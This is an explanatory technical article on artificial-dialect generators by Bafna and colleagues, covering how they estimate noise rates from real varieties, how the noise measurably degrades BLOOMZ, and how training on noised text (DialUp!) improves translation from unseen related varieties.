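To tell function words from content words, the program uses Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages with each word labeled by part of speech. Words with grammatical labels, such as preposition or pronoun, count as function words, and all others count as content words. Because there are few function words, even a small corpus contains nearly all of them.

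Bafna and colleagues assume that the function words of related languages are mostly distant cognates of about the same length. The program therefore changes their sounds heavily, at the same per-letter rates as for endings. *DialUp!* raises the rate from 0.5 to 0.8, which matters for short words. At the 2024 rate of 0.5, a two-letter word such as *to* has a $0.5^2$, or 25%, chance of staying the same even when the program has selected it for change. At 0.8, the chance is 4%. Unless the program retries when no letter changes, the 2024 setting alters noticeably fewer short function words than $\theta_f$ suggests.

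Content words get a different treatment because the noiser imitates words that have no common origin, such as the Lucerne verb *bruched* where Standard German has *nutzen* ("use"). The replacement is an invented word. The program first draws its length $k$ from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the length $l$ of the original word:

$$P(k) = \frac{l^k e^{-l}}{k!}$$

For a six-letter word, the replacement has between four and eight letters about 70% of the time. Once the length is set, the program generates the letters with a character 3-gram model, which picks each letter according to how often it follows the previous two in the corpus, so the result looks like a word of the language. The program can't use a result that is already in the vocabulary.

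Bafna and colleagues show the two word noisers on an English sentence about foster care, with rates of $\theta_f = 0.5$ for function words and $\theta_c = 0.3$ for content words. The opening, "Foster care is supposed to provide all the necessities", becomes "Foster cyal es constaines du provide ayl the necessities". Later in the sentence, *that* becomes *did*, *they* becomes *dee* and *previously* becomes *smerstrainges*. Five of the nine distinct function words and three of the nine content words change, close to the set rates. The word *were* occurs twice and stays the same both times.

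The change from *that* to *did* accidentally produces an English word with another meaning, and the vocabulary check doesn't prevent this because it applies only to invented content words. The check can also miss real words among those. In the German sentence about a satellite, *ins* ("into the") was replaced with *wange*, which is the German word for "cheek" without its capital letter. The lists are also imperfect, since *ins* is a preposition fused with an article, but its replacement seems to come from the content-word noiser.

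### The four noisers together

The noisers run in a fixed order: sounds, endings, then the two kinds of word. A made-up English sentence shows what each adds.

| Noiser | Substitutions drawn | Sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | The farmer walked to the market and talked to the baker. |
| Sounds | *k* to *g* between *l* and *e*; *a* to *o* between *m* and *r* | The farmer walged to the morket and talged to the baker. |
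| Endings | *-ed* to *-it* | The farmer walgit to the morket and talgit to the baker. |
| Function words | *the* to *da*; *to* to *du* | Da farmer walgit du da morket and talgit du da baker. |
| Content words | *market* to *stombry* | Da farmer walgit du da stombry and talgit du da baker. |

*Farmer* keeps its *a* because the letter stands between *f* and *r*. The last step replaces *morket* with an entirely invented word, which erases the earlier change from *market*. Bafna and colleagues allow this overwriting on purpose. They chose this order because, they argue, vocabulary is usually the most changeable part of a language, while sounds and endings change more gradually.

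How much gets overwritten follows from the rates. For a content word with an ending on the list, and leaving sound changes aside, there are three possible results:

$$P(\text{unchanged}) = (1-\theta_m)(1-\theta_c)$$

$$P(\text{new ending only}) = \theta_m(1-\theta_c)$$

$$P(\text{invented word}) = \theta_c$$

With rates like those of Maithili relative to Hindi ($\theta_m = 0.34$ and $\theta_c = 0.20$), 27% of such words get only a new ending. With rates like those of Icelandic relative to German ($\theta_m = 0.68$ and $\theta_c = 0.75$), the share is 17%, although the rate for endings is twice as high. Differences in endings therefore matter less when two varieties are further apart in vocabulary. Bafna and colleagues mention an alternative in which the stem changes and the altered ending stays, but they did not try it.

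Each substitution applies throughout the test set, so an artificial dialect is consistent, as real dialects largely are. A second run at the same rates draws different substitutions and so produces a different dialect, which can be easier or harder for a model than the first.

### What a noise rate measures

A rate of 0.05 changes far more text when it applies to sounds than to words. The sound noiser can change any letter, so a six-letter word stays the same only if none of its letters change. At $\theta_p = 0.05$, the probability of this is $0.95^6$, or about 0.74, so roughly a quarter of six-letter words change. A sentence of ten such words has a probability of $0.95^{60}$, or under 5%, of staying the same. The table gives the share of words that change at three rates, assuming that every sound change alters the spelling.

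| Word length | $\theta_p = 0.05$ | $\theta_p = 0.10$ | $\theta_p = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 letters | 14% | 27% | 39% |
| 6 letters | 26% | 47% | 62% |
| 10 letters | 40% | 65% | 80% |

At $\theta_c = 0.05$, by contrast, a content word has a 5% chance of changing, whatever its length. The noisers also differ in how much they damage each word they change. One changed letter usually leaves a word recognizable, a changed ending leaves the stem, and an invented word leaves nothing of the original. Comparing noisers at equal rates is therefore meaningful only for the two that replace whole words. Bafna and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

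The rates also apply to distinct units, not to each occurrence in a text. With $\theta_f = 0.05$, *the* is as likely to change as a rare preposition. Across generated dialects, an average of 5% of the function words on a page will change, but the share is much higher in a dialect that changes *the* and lower in most others. This share varies less for content words, because a language has thousands of them and none is nearly as common as *the*.

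The same rate also has different effects in different languages. Srivastava and Chiang used the sound noiser to make training text for Llama-2 and wanted it to disturb the text about as much as random character noise. They counted tokens to choose a maximum rate for each language, which was 0.45 for German, 0.30 for Italian and 0.25 for Arabic. They left half the documents unchanged and drew a rate between zero and the maximum for each of the others, so the average rates were only 0.11, 0.07 and 0.06. But some German documents had rates near 0.45, which changes about 97% of six-letter words, far more than has been estimated for any real dialect.

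They left out the other noisers because those rely on statistics learned from text in each language. The sound noiser works directly on the letters, but somebody still has to write its table of letters and sounds for each new language.

### Estimating the rates of a real dialect

Bafna and colleagues also estimate the rates that would produce a real dialect, treating it as if the four noisers had altered its standard language. This requires only a list of standard words paired with their dialect equivalents. They took the lists from Google Translate where it covered the dialect, and otherwise built them with a program that matches words occurring in the same pairs of translated sentences.

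An artificial dialect changes a unit everywhere or nowhere, but real dialects have exceptions and word lists have errors. Bafna and colleagues therefore calculate, for each unit $u$, the share of its $n_u$ occurrences that changed, $c_u / n_u$, and average these shares over all $N$ units:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \frac{c_u}{n_u}$$

Suppose a word list contains four endings. The first changes in all 8 of its words, the second in 3 of 6, the third in none of 10 and the fourth in none of 20. Averaging the four shares gives an estimate of $(1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375$, while pooling all the words would give 11 out of 44, or 0.25. Averaging gives each ending the same weight however common it is, which fits a generator that draws each ending once.

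The program must also decide which noiser would have caused each difference. Function words are simple, because any difference counts towards $\theta_f$. For content words, it uses the normalized edit distance, which is usually the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other, divided by the length of the longer word. A distance of 0 means the words are identical, and a distance of 1 means they have nothing in common.

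The main text of the 2024 paper seems to have high and low reversed. It attributes a difference to sound change if the distance is high, and to a replaced word if it is low. With the usual meaning of distance, this would treat nearly identical words as unrelated. An appendix describes checking for a high distance when estimating $\theta_c$, which is the only reading that makes sense. The main text may mean a similarity score, in which case its wording would be correct.

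The distance threshold for German is 0.5. Going from *nutzen* to the Bernese *nutzä* takes two edits, and the longer word has six letters, so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33, and the pair is correctly classed as cognate. The distance from *nutzen* to the Lucerne *bruched* is 5/7, or 0.71, and the pair is correctly classed as unrelated. But *heute* and the Bernese *hüt* are cognates with a distance of 3/5, or 0.6, so the same threshold would wrongly class *hüt* as a replaced word. Short words that have lost a sound or two are especially likely to be misclassified.

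Once a pair counts as cognate, the program finds the smallest set of edits between the two words and counts changes with the same neighbouring letters towards $\theta_p$. It estimates $\theta_m$ only from pairs with identical stems. This excludes many pairs but should not bias the estimate if endings change independently of stems, as they do in the generator. A difference counts towards $\theta_c$ only if the dialect word is also absent from the standard vocabulary.

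The table shows the estimates for a selection of the varieties studied.

| Variety | Standard language | Sounds | Endings | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awadhi | Hindi | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Maithili | Hindi | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Malay | Indonesian | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Galician | Spanish | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Occitan | French | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
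| Danish | German | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Icelandic | German | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Najdi Arabic | Modern Standard Arabic | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moroccan Arabic | Modern Standard Arabic | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Function words differ most, even between closely related varieties. Awadhi shares most of its content words with Hindi but has different forms for two thirds of the function words. Even a low sound-change rate of 0.05 affects a quarter of six-letter words, as calculated earlier. The estimates for Najdi are close to zero for everything except sounds, probably because the Najdi test sentences overlap with Modern Standard Arabic.

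To see how much errors in the word lists matter, Bafna and colleagues checked 300 entries by hand for Maithili and another 300 for Chhattisgarhi. The estimates from the corrected lists were all within 0.05 of the originals except the content-word rate of Chhattisgarhi, which fell by 0.1 from 0.18. The two words in a wrong pairing usually look nothing alike, so the program counts them as a replaced word. It also does this when the list pairs a word with a synonym. For example, the French list pairs *certain* with the Occitan *qualques*, although *qualques* is a cognate of another French word for "some", *quelques*.

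With these estimates, one can generate an artificial dialect that is as far from the standard as a real one. At the rates estimated for Galician, the Spanish sentence *La investigación todavía se ubica en su etapa inicial* ("The research is still at its initial stage") becomes *La invesdigación todyvío so uboca on ci etapa schiga*. The result has about as many changes of each kind as Galician does, but it contains Galician words only by accident.

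Matching a real dialect's rates of change does not reproduce its pattern of changes, however. A dialect might turn every *k* into *g* and change no other sound. Every string with *k* in the middle would then count as always changed and every other string as never changed, which gives a $\theta_p$ of about 1/26, or 0.04, if all letters occur in equally many contexts. With $\theta_p$ set to 0.04, the generator scatters its changes over all letters and contexts, and a 26-letter alphabet allows nearly 19,000 such strings. A reader could learn the first dialect's change as a single rule but would have to learn the artificial dialect's changes one by one.

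Bafna and colleagues derived their default rates for training from 18 real language pairs. The averages are 0.05 for sounds, 0.3 for endings and 0.5 for function words. *DialUp!* also uses upper limits of 0.07, 0.5 and 0.8, which leave out what the researchers considered clear outliers. The package uses these limits as its default settings. The limit for sounds is below the estimates for Galician and Occitan, so the package's defaults may be too mild for some Romance varieties.

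The rate for replacing content words with invented ones was set to 0.001, far below any estimate from real dialects, because higher rates gave worse results in early trials. An invented word has no connection with the word in any real dialect, so a model gains nothing by learning it. Invented words are still useful for testing, because they show how a model handles vocabulary it cannot have learned.

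### What the noisers cannot imitate

The noisers do not change word order or other grammar, and they cannot convert one script into another. Even for changes to sounds, endings and words, they suit some languages much better than others.

The ending noiser works best for languages like Spanish or Hindi, where a word usually has one ending that carries several pieces of grammatical information. Arabic also builds words by fitting vowels and extra letters around a root. The root *k-t-b*, "write", gives *kataba* ("he wrote") and *maktūb* ("written"). Egyptian Arabic has *biyiktib* for "he writes", with a prefix *bi-* that the standard *yaktubu* lacks. The noiser cannot add this prefix because it changes only the ends of words. Arabic spelling also hides many differences in pronunciation, so written dialects differ from the standard more in words, grammar and level of formality, which random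 letter changes do not imitate.

Turkish can add several endings to one word. *Evlerimizde* ("in our houses") consists of *ev* ("house"), the plural *-ler*, *-imiz* ("our") and *-de* ("in"). If a real dialect had a different plural ending, it would replace *-ler* in both *evler* ("houses") and *evlerimizde*. The noiser compares only the ends of words, so it can change *-ler* in the first word and leave it in the second, or treat *-imizde* as a single ending. Bafna and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why training on artificial dialects helped Turkic languages less than Indian and Romance ones.

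The noisers also change names. In one Spanish example, *Montevideo* becomes *Montevidyo*, which a dialect writer would be unlikely to use. A model that fails to recognize the city then loses points for a difficulty that rarely occurs in real dialects. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that names should stay unchanged, but the 2024 generator does not identify them.

Some of the spellings are impossible too. A German sentence generated at the rates for Danish contains *ßu* for *zu* ("to"), although no German word begins with *ß*. In Hindi, the output sometimes uses a full vowel letter where the script requires a vowel sign. A model may have trouble with these strings simply because they never occur in dialect or standard text.

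The noisers also don't model differences in how two varieties use the words they share. Hindi speakers usually say *kitab* for "book", and Marathi speakers say *pustak*, which Hindi speakers also understand. The noisers cannot make a text use *pustak* instead. They can only distort *kitab* or replace it with a word that doesn't exist. They don't model shifts in meaning either, like the one between Javanese and Indonesian *kaya*. In fact, the vocabulary check stops the program from replacing a content word with an existing word that means something else.

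In *DialUp!*, Bafna and colleagues tried adding differences in word choice to their artificial dialects. For Hindi, Turkish, Arabic, Indonesian and Italian, they used WordNets, databases that group words with the same meaning. With a probability of 0.1 or 0.3, the program reduced a word to its dictionary form, swapped it for a random synonym, put the original ending back and then applied the usual noisers. This did not significantly improve translation. Random synonyms may be a poor imitation of a dialect's consistent preferences, or the models may have already learned the synonyms, since they came from the standard language.

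Dialects also borrow words from third languages, as some Arabic and Turkic varieties have from a colonial language, and the model being tested may have learned those words. Words invented by the 3-gram model are always new to the tested model, so they make such a dialect look harder than it is.

Bafna and colleagues suggest refinements for several of these problems. The sound noiser could make changes that are common in a particular language family more likely, instead of choosing among all similar sounds with equal probability. Grammatical tools could find the real endings, and the content-word noiser could change common words more often than rare ones. They warn that some of these refinements might make it harder to estimate the rates of real dialects, because the current method relies on every unit having the same chance of changing.

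## What artificial dialects show about where models break

In 2024, Bafna and colleagues used the generator to measure how each kind of change on its own affects BLOOMZ-7B1, the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ. They altered test sets in seven languages (Hindi, Indonesian, Arabic, German, French, Spanish and English) and recorded how scores fell as they raised the noise rates.

### The experiment

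The model did three tasks. It translated sentences from FLORES-200 into English, and Bafna and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU. In XStoryCloze, it read a four-sentence story and chose the better of two endings. In XNLI, it read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. XStoryCloze has no French or German version, and XNLI has no Indonesian one.

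Bafna and colleagues also considered harder multiple-choice tests, but BLOOMZ scored close to chance on many of them even in the standard language, so those tests couldn't show how much a dialect lowers its performance. On the Hindi version of ARC, a set of school science questions mostly with four options, it got 21.7% right, which is worse than guessing.

Of the six series of tests, one varied only sounds, one only endings and one only function words. The other three varied content words while the rate for function words stayed at 0, 0.5 or 0.8. Every test for a given language and task used the same 300 items. The prompts were in English and contained no worked examples. For altered text, the translation prompt asked for a translation from "a dialect of" the language, because BLOOMZ did better with that wording.

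### Performance degradation

Performance degradation is the share of its above-chance score that a model loses:

$$PD = \frac{b - s_\theta}{b - s_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $b$ is the score on the standard language, $s_\theta$ is the score on the artificial dialect made at noise rate $\theta$, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is the score expected from guessing, which is 0 for translation, 33.3% for XNLI and 50% for XStoryCloze.

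The formula in the 2024 paper has the numerator reversed, as $(s_\theta - s_{\text{rand}}) - (b - s_{\text{rand}})$, which makes losses negative, but the paper's results list them as positive numbers. For example, BLOOMZ scored 56.4 BLEU on Hindi and 37.0 on Awadhi, and the table lists the loss as 34.4%, which is $(56.4 - 37.0)/56.4$.

On XNLI the same percentage loss corresponds to far fewer points. BLOOMZ got 51.0% of the Hindi questions right, only 17.7 points above chance (33.3%). A fall to 45.0% would be a loss of $6/17.7$, or 34%, and a fall to chance would be a loss of 100%.

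### What each kind of change costs

Averaged over the languages, the loss rose roughly linearly with the noise rate for every kind of noise in all three tasks. For a given kind of noise, the slope was about the same in each task. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the loss depends mostly on the distance between the varieties, so a result on one task can predict the result on another. If BLOOMZ loses 30% in translation from some dialect of Hindi, its XNLI score should fall from 51.0% to about 45.7%. The prediction is based on averages over several languages and on three tasks that all test comprehension.

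The rates of real dialects show which parts of each line matter in practice. The table lists estimated rates for five close relatives of Hindi (Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi, Magahi and Maithili) next to the main finding for each noiser.

| Change | Rate in five relatives of Hindi | Effect on BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 0.04–0.07 | Steepest rise in loss |
| Endings | 0.24–0.34 | Gentle rise, to a loss of 50–70% when every listed ending changes |
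| Function words | 0.67–0.81 | Smaller loss than for content words at the same rate |
| Content words | 0.14–0.24 | Larger loss than for function words at the same rate |

Changing content words harms translation more than changing function words, because a model can often work out the grammar from the remaining vocabulary. In one Spanish sentence about the first domesticated goats, the noiser turned *las* ("the") into *luc* and *fueron* ("were") into *fiaom*, and BLOOMZ still produced a nearly correct translation. In another sentence, the noiser replaced the words for "satellite", "then" and "almost", and part of the phrase for "instantly", with invented words, and the translation began "The devasalv in space receives the call and, vircap, reflects it back".

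Models sometimes use general knowledge to infer the meaning of altered words. In a Spanish sentence saying that matter consists of "small particles called atoms", the noiser replaced the words for "composed", "particles" and "small". BLOOMZ still translated the sentence correctly, presumably because the word for "atoms" was unchanged and such sentences are common.

However, part of the difference in performance loss may come from how severely the program changes the words rather than from their type, because it distorts function words but replaces content words completely.

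Each changed function word does less damage than a changed content word, but in real dialects enough function words differ to make up for this. Even at Awadhi's rate of function-word change, the loss is considerable. The three series for content words had similar slopes but started higher when more function words had changed, so the losses from the two kinds of word roughly add up. Bafna and colleagues infer that handling function words could recover a good part of the loss with little effort, because a short word list is enough.

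With endings altered at $\theta_m = 0.6$, the Spanish sentence about the Great Pyramid, which contained *tumbuc* and *esposuc*, had nearly the same translation as the original. Only the word "great" was missing, because the stems carried enough information. If performance falls linearly with the rate, a rate of 0.3, typical of the relatives of Hindi, lowers it by about 15–21%.

Sound changes did the most damage relative to how often they were applied, and the damage could spread beyond the altered words. One Spanish sentence, addressed to visitors at the site of a mass grave, includes the phrase *fosa común* ("mass grave"). The noiser changed several words around this phrase, such as *olvide* ("forget") to *ylvide* and *usted* ("you") to *ustat*, but left the phrase itself unchanged. BLOOMZ copied *ylvide*, *ustat* and *fosa común* into its English output, although it had translated *fosa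 común* correctly in the unaltered sentence.

Equal rates of change alter very different amounts of text, so the steep line for sounds does not mean that a sound change is worse than a changed ending or a lost word. Only the lines for function and content words share a scale. The others are better compared at the rates of a particular dialect, such as 0.04 for sounds and 0.34 for endings in Maithili. Partly for this reason, Bafna and colleagues plotted the real varieties on their curves, and found that even closely related varieties have sound rates high enough to cause a significant loss.

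### Which languages suffered most

Changing word endings reduced performance most in Arabic and Indonesian. Bafna and colleagues suggest that this is because endings carry more information in these languages. The reason may be simpler for Arabic. Its script leaves out most short vowels, so written words are short and a changed ending alters a larger part of each one.

Changing content words hurt performance most in German, possibly because of its compounds. The French for "sunrise" is *lever du soleil*, while the German is a single word, *Sonnenaufgang*. At $\theta_c = 0.3$, the noiser erases the German word 30% of the time but erases both *lever* and *soleil* only 9% of the time, and one surviving word is often enough to guess the meaning.

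German also had the smallest share of BLOOMZ's training text among the languages tested, at only 0.21%, so the model had less to go on when guessing a missing word. Averaged over the noise rates, the losses were higher for German, Arabic, Indonesian and Hindi than for French and Spanish, which had larger shares. Bafna and colleagues conclude that more exposure to a standard language helps a model handle related varieties it has not seen.

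This conclusion rests on a handful of languages that differ in other ways too. French and Spanish are related, so a distorted word in one may resemble a word in the other. BLOOMZ also scored higher on standard Indonesian (60.0 BLEU) and Hindi (56.4) than on standard Spanish (42.9), although it was more proficient in Spanish. Test sentences that leaked into the training data could have inflated the Indonesian and Hindi scores, and with them the measured losses. But inflated scores can't fully explain the differences in loss, because French had a high score and a small loss, while German had a low score and a large loss.

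### Why one artificial dialect is not enough

Two artificial dialects made at the same rates can differ a lot in difficulty. Bafna and colleagues measured this variation by generating ten dialects of Hindi and ten of Arabic at each of three settings. The table shows the standard deviation of the loss, in percentage points.

| Task | Hindi, words | Hindi, endings | Hindi, sounds | Arabic, words | Arabic, endings | Arabic, sounds |
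|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| XNLI | 18.1 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| XStoryCloze | 16.5 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 20.3 |

The settings were $\theta_f = 0.5$ and $\theta_c = 0.3$ for words, $\theta_m = 0.5$ for endings, and $\theta_p = 0.1$ for sounds. Translation gave the steadiest measurement in every column but the last, usually by a wide margin.

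Bafna and colleagues explain this by how much of the input each task uses. A translation has to account for every word, so each altered word lowers its quality a little, and the total loss grows with the amount of noise. A model may need only a few words to answer an XNLI question, so the result depends on whether those words are altered.

The most important words in XNLI are the labels, the three words in the tested language from which the model picks its answer. Even without noise, BLOOMZ always chose the Spanish label for contradiction when it was "No", perhaps because the word is also English, and scored 33%, the same as guessing. Bafna and colleagues found the scores very sensitive to whether the noiser had changed a label. Since each substitution applies throughout the test set, an altered label affects all 300 questions, so this problem has to be addressed by adding dialects rather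 than questions.

The difference in spread between XNLI and translation probably comes partly from how the spread is calculated. For Hindi with word noise, the 18.1% spread on XNLI is 3.2 accuracy points, because BLOOMZ scored only 17.7 points above chance. The 4.4% spread in translation is 2.5 BLEU points. Accuracy points and BLEU points are not equivalent, but the raw scores varied by similar amounts, and the small margin above chance makes the percentage larger on XNLI.

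The main curves use only one artificial dialect per setting. That is enough for translation and for averages over several languages, but not for a single language on a classification task, where the lines for Hindi and Arabic were jagged. Bafna and colleagues reran the most erratic case, XNLI with varying content-word noise and $\theta_f = 0.8$, averaging ten dialects at each rate, and the lines became much smoother. Averaging ten dialects reduces a standard deviation of 18.1 to about 5.7. Matching the precision of a single translation run for Hindi word noise would take about 17 XNLI dialects.

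The results also vary between single sentences. The average loss rises smoothly, but Bafna and colleagues could not easily predict from a sentence whether BLOOMZ would translate it correctly.

### Several changes at once

Bafna and colleagues tested only one combination of noisers, and only for Hindi. They set $\theta_f$ and $\theta_m$ to 0.5 and varied $\theta_c$. In translation and XNLI, the loss was about the same as from word noise alone, so the smaller of the two losses seemed to add little.

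Overwriting explains some of this, since an invented word erases any altered ending on the word it replaces. But at $\theta_c = 0.2$, 40% of the content words with a listed ending still have an altered one, and these endings added little to the loss. Perhaps the missing words had already spoiled the sentences that the altered endings would have spoiled.

This finding fits poorly with the hand analysis of Awadhi, where changed endings and changed function words close together caused most of the errors. That analysis recorded which differences each failed sentence contained, but not whether the sentence would still have failed without some of them. The changed function words alone might have been enough to break many of those sentences. It is also possible that changes scattered at random do less harm than the clustered changes in real Awadhi.

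On XStoryCloze, by contrast, the combined loss was close to the sum of the separate losses, and exceeded it at high rates of content-word change. This could be chance, since the standard deviation between dialects was 16.5 points for Hindi word noise, and Bafna and colleagues mention the variance as a possible reason.

Recent work on other kinds of altered English also finds no single rule for how the effects of changes combine. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) applied informal spellings, typos and punctuation errors in sequence. Together they did less damage than the sum of their separate effects (0.47 against 0.69), because later changes often hit words that earlier ones had already altered.

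In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined typos with rule-based rewrites that imitate learners' English. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rewrites modelled on Arabic speakers lowered GPT-5.2's score by 25.1 points, heavy typos lowered it by 5.8, and the two together lowered it by 32.2, slightly more than the sum of the separate losses. Averaged over all four models, the losses on this test were additive. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-8B's combined loss was 11 points smaller than the sum. On two tests of open-ended answers, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had combined losses larger than the sum.

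Liu and colleagues checked a sample of the rewritten prompts by hand and found that only 60–73%, depending on the language imitated, kept both the meaning and the key information. So some of the loss comes from questions that nobody could answer correctly.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have measured these loss curves on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the slopes come from a model that is several years old. The later work with the noisers, by Srivastava and Chiang and in *DialUp!*, is about training and does not measure how loss grows with each kind of noise in a current model. Bafna and colleagues expected the individual trends to differ between models.

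*Trans-EnV* (2025) converted standard English tests into many other varieties of English and found that models' scores dropped more on varieties further from Standard American English. This agrees with the rising lines for BLOOMZ, but the study measures distance by grammar, which the noisers do not change.

Current models may cope better than BLOOMZ with missing content words. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that language models could recover much of the meaning of English texts in which most or all content words had been replaced with nonsense. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". However, the function words and the ending *-ed* were intact, and these are often the parts that differ most in a real dialect.

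When no familiar words remain, even a strong model fails to translate. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) disguised ten languages by swapping every letter for another according to a fixed table, with vowels replacing vowels and consonants replacing consonants. GPT-5.1 translated the disguised text into English with a BLEU score below 5, and most of that came from copied names and punctuation. Even with a dictionary, three sample translations and grammar notes in the prompt, only 11.9% of its translations scored above the minimum on an automatic error checker. Unlike a dialect, the disguise leaves no words that resemble the original. It is more regular than any dialect, since one short table describes it completely, yet language models could not reverse it even with step-by-step instructions.

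Repeating the 2024 experiment would take little compute. Bafna and colleagues estimate that the original took about 882 test runs and 220 hours of GPU time, and their code is public. The classification results might be steadier with a newer model, because its baseline score would be further above chance. If it got 90% of the XNLI questions right, a spread of 3.2 points between dialects would be 5.6% of its above-chance score, compared with 18.1% for BLOOMZ.

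## Training models on artificial dialects

Bafna and colleagues first used their noisers to measure how much a model's performance drops on dialect-like text, and then to reduce that drop. *DialUp! Modeling the Language Continuum* describes two methods. Model-to-data adaptation trains the model on many artificial dialects so that it performs better on real dialects it was not trained on. Data-to-model adaptation leaves the model unchanged and replaces words in the dialect input with standard ones before the model processes the text.

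Model-to-data adaptation doesn't require dialect text or knowing in advance which dialect will come up. Data-to-model adaptation needs a word list for each dialect but no training, so it also works with commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change.

### Altering the training text

Bafna and colleagues begin with 100,000 pairs of standard-language and English sentences from WikiMatrix, a collection of sentences matched automatically across the language editions of Wikipedia. The noisers alter only the standard-language sentences. The researchers then fine-tune the model with LoRA in one pass over the altered pairs, which takes about three hours on a single data-centre GPU. They do a separate run for each language family, so the model trained on altered Italian has not seen altered Hindi.

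The training text has to contain many artificial dialects. If it contained only one, the model could memorize that dialect's substitutions, such as *-as* always becoming *-uc*, which would be useless for any real dialect. Substitutions in different dialects contradict each other, so the model can only learn the more general rule that a word resembling a familiar one, or with an unfamiliar ending, probably means the same as the familiar word.

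There are two ways of choosing how far the artificial dialects lie from the standard. In the shell variant, every dialect has the same four noise rates, based on the averages for real language pairs. In the cloud variant, the dialects lie at ten distances. At step $i$, each rate is

$$\theta_i = \theta_{\max}\cdot\frac{i}{10}$$

and each step supplies a tenth of the training text.

| Variant | Sounds | Endings | Function words | Content words |
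|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, all text | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Cloud, step 1 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| Cloud, step 5 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.0005 |
| Cloud, step 10 ($\theta_{\max}$) | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.001 |

The names "shell" and "cloud" come from picturing the standard language as a point and the noise rates as distances from it. The shell's dialects all lie on one surface around the point, and the cloud's fill the space inside. The cloud looks like the better match for a dialect continuum, where real varieties lie at all distances. But its noise rates are also lower than the shell's, averaging about 0.039 for sounds, 0.28 for endings and 0.44 for function words over the ten steps. A difference in results between the two could therefore come from the amount of noise or from its spread.

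### The models, the varieties and the baselines

Bafna and colleagues adapted the 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M-100 (2020), a translation-only model, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 (2024), a general language model. They tested both on translation into English from 49 varieties in six families, listed here with each family's standard language in parentheses: 14 Romance (Italian), 11 Austronesian (Indonesian), 8 Arabic (Modern Standard Arabic), 8 French-related Creole (Haitian), 4 Indic (Hindi) and 4 Turkic (Turkish). The test sentences come from FLORES-200, except those for the Creoles, most of which it lacks.

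"Variety" is used broadly here, with French and Spanish counted as relatives of Italian, and Samoan as a relative of Indonesian. The researchers chose M2M-100 and Aya-23 because they officially support only 15 and 4 of the 49 varieties, respectively. Testing a model that already knew most of the varieties would reveal little about performance on unseen ones.

They compared the adapted models with three baselines. The first is the original model without further training. The second is trained on the same 100,000 pairs, unaltered, to check whether more training on the standard language is enough. The third is trained on text with random noise, which replaces letters with any letter of the same script at the same rates as the sound noiser and occasionally replaces a word with a random one. This noise has no counterpart to the noisers for endings and function words, so it changes less of the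 text.

### What the training adds

Most of the benefit went to weak varieties, those the original model translated with a BLEU score below 25. M2M-100 had 38 of these and Aya-23 had 31. The table gives their average score before adaptation and the gain in BLEU points from random noise and from the shell variant.

| Family | M2M-100 before | Random noise | Shell | Aya-23 before | Random noise | Shell |
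|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 9.6 | +0.6 | +11.5 | 17.1 | +1.9 | +7.9 |
| Indic | 12.6 | +0.4 | +5.0 | 20.4 | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| Creole | 5.9 | +0.9 | +2.7 | 7.3 | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| Turkic | 5.0 | +0.2 | +2.5 | 7.9 | +1.1 | +2.9 |
| Austronesian | 10.8 | +0.2 | +1.9 | 7.6 | −0.4 | +2.1 |
| Arabic | 20.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 | 23.5 | −2.3 | +0.4 |
| Mean of families | 10.7 | +0.4 | +4.1 | 14.0 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

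Training on unaltered text gave the same average gains as random noise, 0.4 and 0.1 points, so practice with the standard language does not explain the improvement. The cloud variant gained 3.5 points with M2M-100 and 3.2 with Aya-23. Although it fits a dialect continuum better than the shell does, it performed no better, and it was 2.4 points worse for the Romance varieties with M2M-100.

COMET scores show the same pattern. The shell variant raised them by 7.6 points for M2M-100 and 6.6 for Aya-23, while random noise lowered them by 0.2 for M2M-100 and raised them by 1.9 for Aya-23.

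The bottom row gives each family equal weight, however many varieties it has. The Romance family accounts for much of the average. Without it, M2M-100's mean gain drops from 4.1 to 2.6 points. Aya-23's Arabic figure is based on a single variety, Moroccan. Most of Aya-23's gain on the Creoles other than Haitian comes from plain fine-tuning on Haitian, which raised their scores by 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the shell variant. The original model scored only 8.9 on Haitian, and plain fine-tuning raised that by about 20 points.

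The original M2M-100 often copied unfamiliar phrases into its English output, while the adapted model translated them. For example, the original model left the Ligurian phrase *da redue a mortalitæ do Ebola* unchanged, and the adapted model translated it as "to reduce Ebola mortality". The original model produced nothing for the Crimean Tatar word for "announcement", which differs from Turkish *açıklama* mainly in one consonant.

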